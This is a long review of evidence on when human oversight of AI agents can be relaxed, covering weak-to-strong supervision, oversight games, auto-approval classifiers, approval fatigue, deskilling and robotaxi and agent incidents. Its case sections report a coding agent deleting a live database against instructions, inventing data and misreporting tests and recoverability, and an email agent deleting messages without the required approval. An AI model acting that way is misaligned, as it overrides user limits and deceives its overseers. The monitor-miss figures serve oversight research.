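All of these rules reduce guidance before the model is reliable. In the experiments by Phan's group, the model made four unaided attempts at a problem in each round, and a single success removed a segment of the hint. By their formula, the hints shrink on average once each attempt has about a 16% chance of success. As in the circuit lesson, reducing guidance this early does no harm in training, but a team that stopped checking an agent's work at that success rate would accept errors in about five tasks out of six.

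### Agents that lose their external support

Agents need guidance over many steps, so there is more of it to withdraw. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts an agent one step before the end of a successful run and moves the starting point earlier as the agent succeeds, until it can do the whole task. Reisslein and colleagues also worked backward, removing the last step of a circuit solution first.

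*R²Orch* (2026) withdraws guidance based on measured performance. Its agent works with a set of written skills, and the training program continually tests whether the agent still needs each one by hiding it at random in some attempts. If the agent does as well without a skill as with it, the program withdraws that skill. Because the skills are hidden at random, the comparison avoids the confusion of cause and effect that affects studies of parents and teenagers.

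The experiment closest to reducing oversight is in *Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026). A harness is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. The one in this experiment had four layers: tools for searching and reading code, a record of progress, a fixed workflow, and a verifier that checked draft answers and could send them back.

Yang and colleagues point out a problem with training on successful runs that used such a harness. The agent in a recording may have looked for more evidence only because the verifier rejected its draft. A model that imitates the recording learns to respond to a rejection but may not learn to notice a weak draft by itself.

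To prevent this, the researchers added the missing judgments to the training data, such as whether a draft had enough support. They trained the model in stages on runs recorded with fewer and fewer layers, and tested every version with all four harnesses. Some versions scored about as well with only the tools as the starting version did with the full harness. For the smaller of two models, the best-known gain came after training on runs without the verifier and the workflow, which raised its tools-only scores by 5.0 and 3.1 points on two tests. Further training did not consistently help.

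An agent can apparently learn to do some of the checking that its verifier does. However, these agents only answered questions about code and could not change it, and their scores measured how well their final answers matched a reference. The versions that did well without support were also chosen from several, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results from a single attempt.

### Supervisors weaker than the learner

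So far the guidance has come from a teacher who knew the answer, and in the mathematics experiments a program could also check the result. People supervising a system that is better than they are at a task may not know the answer or have a program that can check it.

In the simulation by Phan's group, a reliable checker made up for unreliable reference solutions. The researchers deliberately made the solutions wrong for three of eight difficult kinds of decision. A model trained directly on these solutions got only 12.8% of the hard problems right, because it learned the errors. When the researchers used the same solutions only as hints and kept only the attempts that a checker confirmed, the model reached 99.5%.

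Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens without such a checker. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the experiment in three steps. Researchers first train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. They then train a large model on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers and use its score as the ceiling for how well the large model could have done.

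The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

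A student can do better than its supervisor because it may already have the ability from earlier training. The supervisor's answers then mainly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, so that it copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This improved accuracy on most of their language tasks. However, the method also means relying on the student where the two disagree, which is safe only if the student is usually right then.

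Students fall further short of their ceiling as their supervisors get weaker. In an image-recognition test reported in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), students with a supervisor close to the 74% ceiling recovered much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling. The share they recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. The shortfall is larger than the falling share suggests, because the gap also widens. For example, a student that recovers half of a 10-point gap would end up five points below its ceiling, while one that recovers a quarter of a 40-point gap would end up 30 points below.

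Theoretical work suggests the same. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns that a student trained too long on the weak supervisor's answers starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes, much as the medical trainees picked up those of a biased AI system.

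The measure also works only when researchers have the correct answers and can use them to find the ceiling. On a task that nobody can check, a team would not know whether its student had recovered 80% of the gap or 10%.

### How oversight success falls as the gap widens

Weak-to-strong experiments concern training, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one that is working against it. The paper treats oversight as a game between the two systems and rates them with Elo scores, as in chess. In chess, a 400-point gap means the weaker player can expect to score about one point in 11 games.

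The researchers gave each system a general Elo score for overall capability and a separate one for each game. As general capability rises, the score in a game stays flat while the system is too weak to play properly, then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. The slopes differ between games and between the two roles, so the same gap in general capability can have little effect in one game and decide the outcome in another.

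The four games were Debate, Backdoor Code, Wargames and Mafia, in which players have hidden roles. At a general gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower against still stronger systems.

These figures are for nested oversight, a plan in which trusted systems oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The plan works only if every step succeeds. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. Smaller increases in capability make each step safer but require more steps, so a developer can't make the plan safe simply by going more slowly.

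The spread between the games is probably more informative than any one figure. It suggests that the form of oversight matters a great deal. How much the rates say about real deployments is uncertain, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and real overseers can use other safeguards. (Whether weaker overseers should therefore keep tighter control is a matter of policy.)

### What task scores leave out

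None of these studies shows that a system trained with fading guidance can safely be left unchecked. The hint experiments measured the number of correct answers, and the agents in Yang's experiment could only read code. Engels and colleagues measured oversight itself, but in games, and their systems had not been trained with fading guidance.

Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, show how a good task score can hide the loss of a safeguard. They removed written instructions from agents that control devices such as cameras, as developers do when a newer model no longer seems to need them. They did not train any models. The instructions for a living-room camera, for example, might explain how to start the video and also require every resident's consent. If every resident in the tests has consented, deleting the consent rule does not change the results.

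The researchers deleted each instruction that the agents didn't need for permitted tasks. This removed more than 94% of the instructions, and the agents still completed the tasks. The researchers then repeated the requests with one condition unmet, such as a missing permission. The table shows how many of 108 such requests led to a forbidden action in a simulated environment.

| Model | Full instructions | Reduced instructions | Reduced instructions and a check before each action |
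|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 0 |

The check in the last column was a program outside the model that compared each proposed action with the permissions in force. It stopped every forbidden action, but with the check in place, GPT-5.6-sol completed too few permitted tasks to meet the researchers' standard. Two of the four models sometimes acted without permission even with the full instructions, so the check prevented more violations than restoring the deleted instructions would have.

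Before testing, people had marked each instruction as either a condition for acting or only advice. A team that wants to reduce oversight can test its written conditions in the same way. Conditions that reviewers have been applying from habit, such as not restarting a server while a customer is using it, will be much harder to test.

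## Studies of how people loosen their supervision of AI agents

Reviewers also change their habits as they get used to an agent, usually without anyone planning it. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, six months before the company made auto mode the default for many users.

### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

The researchers used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build their own agents on Anthropic's models. From the API traffic they drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, but they could not link these calls into sessions. The findings about how supervision changes with experience come from Claude Code, where they could follow a session from start to finish. Privacy rules kept the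 researchers from reading the sessions, so they used a Claude model to assess things such as task complexity.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

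The two ends of this range represent different groups, since every user passes through the first 50 sessions but only the heaviest users reach 750. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted the agent from the start, and users who disliked it had probably left. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting.

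The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change affected only a very small share of use. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

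Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest turns with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it grants that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a system to go unchecked. Data from the company's own staff support the conclusion better. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users worked for the developer, and a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

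In the API sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. People may therefore be supervising least on complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to find afterwards.

### Skilled monitoring or growing complacency

Anthropic interprets the two rising curves as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because new users who review each command before it runs can correct the agent by rejecting one, so they have little need to interrupt it.

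Interruptions would rise, though, even if users corrected the agent no more often than before, because corrections that used to be rejections would now count as interruptions. Longer turns could also increase the share of turns that are interrupted. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, doubling the length of turns raises that share from 5% to almost 10% without anyone watching more closely. The researchers also point out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input.

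Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupted to give context or corrections in only about 3% of their turns.

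The less favourable reading is that experienced users approve everything because nothing has gone wrong lately, and interrupt mainly when the agent annoys them. This would produce the same two curves. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to track the same users over time and measure what share of the agent's harmful actions they stop. That share should hold steady or rise with experience if users are monitoring skilfully, and fall if they are becoming complacent. It would also help to count rejections and interruptions together, per action instead of per turn, and to check how often users later had to undo work they had let pass.

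Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, did follow the same people. They studied 400 reviewers on public software projects over about seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. (Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, of 6.7 percentage points.)

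The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people react less to something the more often they see it. They favor this over growing trust because the number of comments fell, and they argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect the code as closely as before.

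However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on, so better code would raise approvals and reduce comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against better code as the explanation, because the code would have improved for everyone at once. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and date.

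In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the consequences of an action, and time pressure. A developer may therefore check less because the agent has done well or because a deadline is near, and a log of approvals would look the same in either case.

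### Approval fatigue

People who get one approval request after another tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and says that users accept 93% of approval prompts. The company's August announcement gives 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of prompt, so the difference is not evidence that users became more careless.

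Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about five in six did so even early on. They had little to lose, since the code was not theirs, and they may have brought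 a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work.

Poor approval prompts probably also contribute to looser supervision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports of file damage in that paper, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

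Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run any command through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it receives, so a user who wanted to stop approving test runs may have permitted almost anything. A team that believes it still has manual approval would need to check its members' settings to be sure.

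Better permission rules may not stop agents from overreaching if users have to write them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of work by an agent that sometimes went beyond what the user had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

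### What auto mode checks and what it misses

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also make unchecked edits inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo them. The classifier examines the agent's other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

It works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

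The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow something risky, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

Anthropic published the first two error rates below with its description of the system and the other two in August. The last rate comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked the classifier to help Anthropic improve it.

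| Test | Cases | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | – | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures because it comes from actions that agents attempted in real work. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

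The tester study also shows that reflexive approval adds little to the classifier. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. But this result applies to people who approve most actions without checking them. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

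Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have kept manual approval for that reason. The comparison also excludes sessions the system did not flag, so it can't show how often harm occurs in either mode.

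In October the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the published figures are only for Claude Code. An agent that sends emails or books travel will make different mistakes from one that edits code, so it needs its own tests.

Users of other agents face a similar choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of proposed and commercial permission systems, finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an AI reviewer over which users may have little or no control. (Claude Code does let users add rules of their own to the classifier.)

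### Complacency and loss of skill

Approval fatigue comes from answering too many requests. Automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works, can develop even when the system makes no requests. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* recounts a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, people who had the aid missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for people who worked without one. Someone who relies on a classifier to flag an agent's risky actions is in the same position as the group with the aid.

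Loss of skill differs from inattention, because even an attentive reviewer can't catch an error she no longer recognises. It would also undermine any plan to restore oversight, since rebuilding reviewers' judgement takes longer than switching approvals back on.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. The date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

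The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change noticeably.

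If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had got used to the software pointing out polyps. That would be closer to complacency than to a loss of skill. It would be surprising if three months undid decades of practice. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected overreliance on the AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. After adjustment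 for differences between patients, this group's detection rate had returned to its original level.

The two studies are compatible. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade after AI is removed. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in finding those. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

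The doctors in the colonoscopy studies all still did the examinations themselves, with or without AI help. A developer who hands most of her programming to an agent gets much less practice than that, so her skills could decline more, but these studies can't show whether they do.

### The argument that overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new data. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when they have to take over. An agent's overseer must also follow a long stream of plans, commands and results while trying to do her own work. They argue that over time she thinks less critically, loses skills and becomes worse at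 overseeing.

Much of the cited evidence is about other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Together with the tester study and the colonoscopy results, it makes parts of the argument plausible. None of these studies measured the whole sequence in the same people, from regular use of an agent to lost skill to missed errors.

The paper's most original and least tested claim, by Mitchell and colleagues, is that using people's approvals to train later models could create a loop that weakens oversight. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, models trained on those approvals will learn to produce such summaries, making careful review even less likely. A developer could test this by comparing models trained on approvals from rested and from tired reviewers.

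Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, for instance having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's.
- Fewer and better decisions, such as approving a finished batch of related changes at once.
- Measurement of the reviewers, including planted errors and checks on whether they spend less time per review.
- Practice, in which people regularly do the work without AI and learn to notice when their attention slips.
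- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Roles and incentives that reward careful review and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it.

The paper acknowledges that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Some measurements can also mislead. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while approvals went up. A manager could take the longer times for more careful reading, but the requests had probably waited longer in a queue.

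The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection a little support, since the doctors in it showed no clear decline after the AI was gone. The paper also argues that better tools and explanations are needed but not enough to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and a better interface can only partly relieve the fatigue of long sessions.

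Monperrus takes nearly the opposite position in *The End of Code Review*, though not in reply to them, arguing that coding agents are now good enough to make traditional human code review unnecessary. If he is right, a decline in human review matters less for the quality of finished code. But an agent can delete a database or leak a password before there is any finished code to review.

Anthropic and Mitchell et al. agree that people approve too much without thinking, and their remedies can be combined. A team could let a classifier handle routine commands and ask people for a few decisions that they have time to consider. Reviewers would still need to keep their skills. Programming without an agent for half a day a week would take a tenth of their working time, which a team that has just dropped approvals to save time may be reluctant to give up.

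## Case reports of autonomy extended too early, and their warning signs

Reviewers who keep their skills still have to recognise when a system has more autonomy than it can handle. Driverless cars offer the best-documented cases, because regulators granted their autonomy in stages and had to give reasons when they withdrew some of it. Cases involving software agents are less well documented, and most reports come from users who lost something.

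### California's stages for driverless cars

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has let companies test automated cars on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. In April 2018 it added a stage for driverless testing and another for deployment, in which companies offer a driverless service to the public. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies hold a permit to test with a driver. Only six have ever received a permit for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment.

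Until 2026, the rules required no minimum number of test miles between stages, so selection may have been less strict than these numbers make it look. To get a deployment permit, a company had to certify that its cars could obey all the rules of the road.

Companies also had to tell the DMV less once they reached deployment, the last stage, when their cars had the most autonomy. Testing permits required reports of crashes and of disengagements, when the automated driving switches off because of a fault or a danger. Deployment permits required neither, as SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out, although federal rules still required crash reports. When driverless cars got stuck in traffic, the DMV found out from social media and the news.

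New rules in April 2026 closed some of these gaps. Ordinary cars must now complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe. They must report crashes, system failures and stranded cars even after deployment.

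Fifty thousand miles is still weak evidence about serious crashes. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates. At that rate, a car has about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The test miles are better evidence about smaller failures, such as sudden hard braking, which happen often enough to count.

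### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had reached the deployment stage by 2023. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from a partly redacted report that Cruise commissioned.

Complaints about driverless cars in San Francisco had been growing for months, including dozens from emergency crews about blocked roads. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission nevertheless allowed both Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid services. A week later, a Cruise car drove through a green light into the path of a fire truck with its lights and siren on. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Cruise kept planning launches in other cities.

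On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an empty self-driving Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had lost track of her and classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The car had requested help from Cruise's remote assistance centre but moved without waiting for an answer.

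Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to move off quickly because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. If so, a fix for a common nuisance contributed to a rare but much worse failure. If the car had waited for a person to confirm that it could move, the dragging would have been prevented, though not the collision.

The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise kept its cars on the road, citing its overall safety record and calling the crash an "extremely rare event". On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), so in effect it went back to the first stage.

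The DMV suspended the permits partly because of how the car behaved and partly because of what Cruise had told it. The suspension order (California DMV, 2023) says that the video Cruise showed the day after the crash ended before the dragging, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. Koopman, following the commissioned report, writes that Cruise showed state officials the full video, but that they apparently missed the dragging or could not see it because of a poor connection. In both accounts, Cruise did not mention the dragging to officials.

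According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), contractors at the remote assistance centre seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. Cruise still left the dragging out of its crash report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. It later admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors ended the taxi service.

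### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of automated freeway driving. Within a year, it had stopped these trips twice. The table draws on Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
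|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo stopped freeway driving, then recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software in June |
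| November 5 | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | The DMV investigated this together with the next incident |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every market |

Freeway driving resumed from June 25 according to the filing, though *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that rides returned gradually from late July. Either way, the repair had been in use for at least three months when the November incidents happened.

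Twelve of the 13 incidents before the recall fell on two days. Waymo's cars share their software, so one flaw can cause the same mistake in many of them at once, whereas human drivers who enter the same kind of closure on one day have made separate mistakes, unless the signs were bad. The 13 incidents are probably closer to three independent failures, on April 11, April 19 and May 18. Likewise, when a company runs hundreds of copies of one coding agent, a single flaw can cause many incidents.

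Like work zones, flooding remained a problem after a repair. In May, two weeks after a recall meant to deal with flooding, Waymo suspended service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

The DMV's response was much narrower than in 2023, because the April rules let it restrict particular roads, hours, weather conditions or fleet sizes. Waymo can still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The DMV has set no date for restoring Waymo's freeway permission. To get it back, the company has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

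### Whether a safer driver can also be a hazard

Waymo answers criticism with its crash record. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The DMV can still be right about freeways, because these figures hardly cover what happened there. Waymo uses human crash rates from ordinary streets and leaves out freeways. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles to the record but no crashes. The data end before November.

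Even if people had been injured in work zones, the total would barely have changed. The published rates imply about 180 crashes with injuries for Waymo and just over 1,000 for human drivers, so five more for Waymo would have lowered the 82% reduction by half a percentage point. Cruise made the same mistake when it cited its overall record after the dragging, because a long record of ordinary driving is weak evidence of how well the software handles a rare situation.

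The 82% figure comes from Waymo but seems broadly credible. The company uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

However, the record supports a narrower claim than "Waymo is safer". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. He added that remote staff help the cars when they have problems, so the record partly reflects their work. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between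 vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The cars' good record is still a strong argument against banning them from ordinary streets. Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes per million miles if passengers took human-driven cars instead. Banning the cars only from freeways, where the evidence against them is strongest, would avoid most of those extra crashes.

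### Two software agents with too much access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change the application's live database as well as its code. Apart from several days of fast progress, Lemkin had little evidence that this access was safe.

Lemkin described the failure in public posts. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. By his account, the agent had invented data to cover up faults and misreported test results before the deletion.

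Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used in development. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. This withdrew the dangerous permission and left the agent free to write code. (The agent's much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause.)

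In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox after it had done well sorting a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive but to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without asking. Yue posted that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier part of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. Her test had checked whether the agent sorted emails sensibly, but not whether the instruction would be retained during a much longer job. A permission setting outside the conversation that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have prevented deletions however long the job became.

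### What the cases leave out

The warning signs in all of these cases are easier to recognize in hindsight. The complaints about blocked streets in 2023 now look like a warning about Cruise. But in January of that year, San Francisco's county transportation authority cited similar problems when it asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's expansion, and Waymo went on to build the record described above. Treating those complaints as proof of serious danger would have meant stopping both companies.

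Most of the cases also don't include how many times the system faced the same situation. Neither Waymo's filing nor the press reports give the number of work zones that its cars passed correctly. Thirteen failures in 1,000 closures would be alarming, but 13 in a million might be better than human drivers manage. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June repair failed completely or made incursions much rarer. The fact that incursions continued was enough for the DMV's purposes.

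Selective reporting can make failures look more or less common than they are. People heard about Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox because Lemkin and Yue have large audiences and chose to post, while thousands of uneventful sessions went unmentioned. But many failures never become public. San Francisco's transportation authority thought it heard about only a fraction of stranded cars, since most stopped late at night when few people were around to call.

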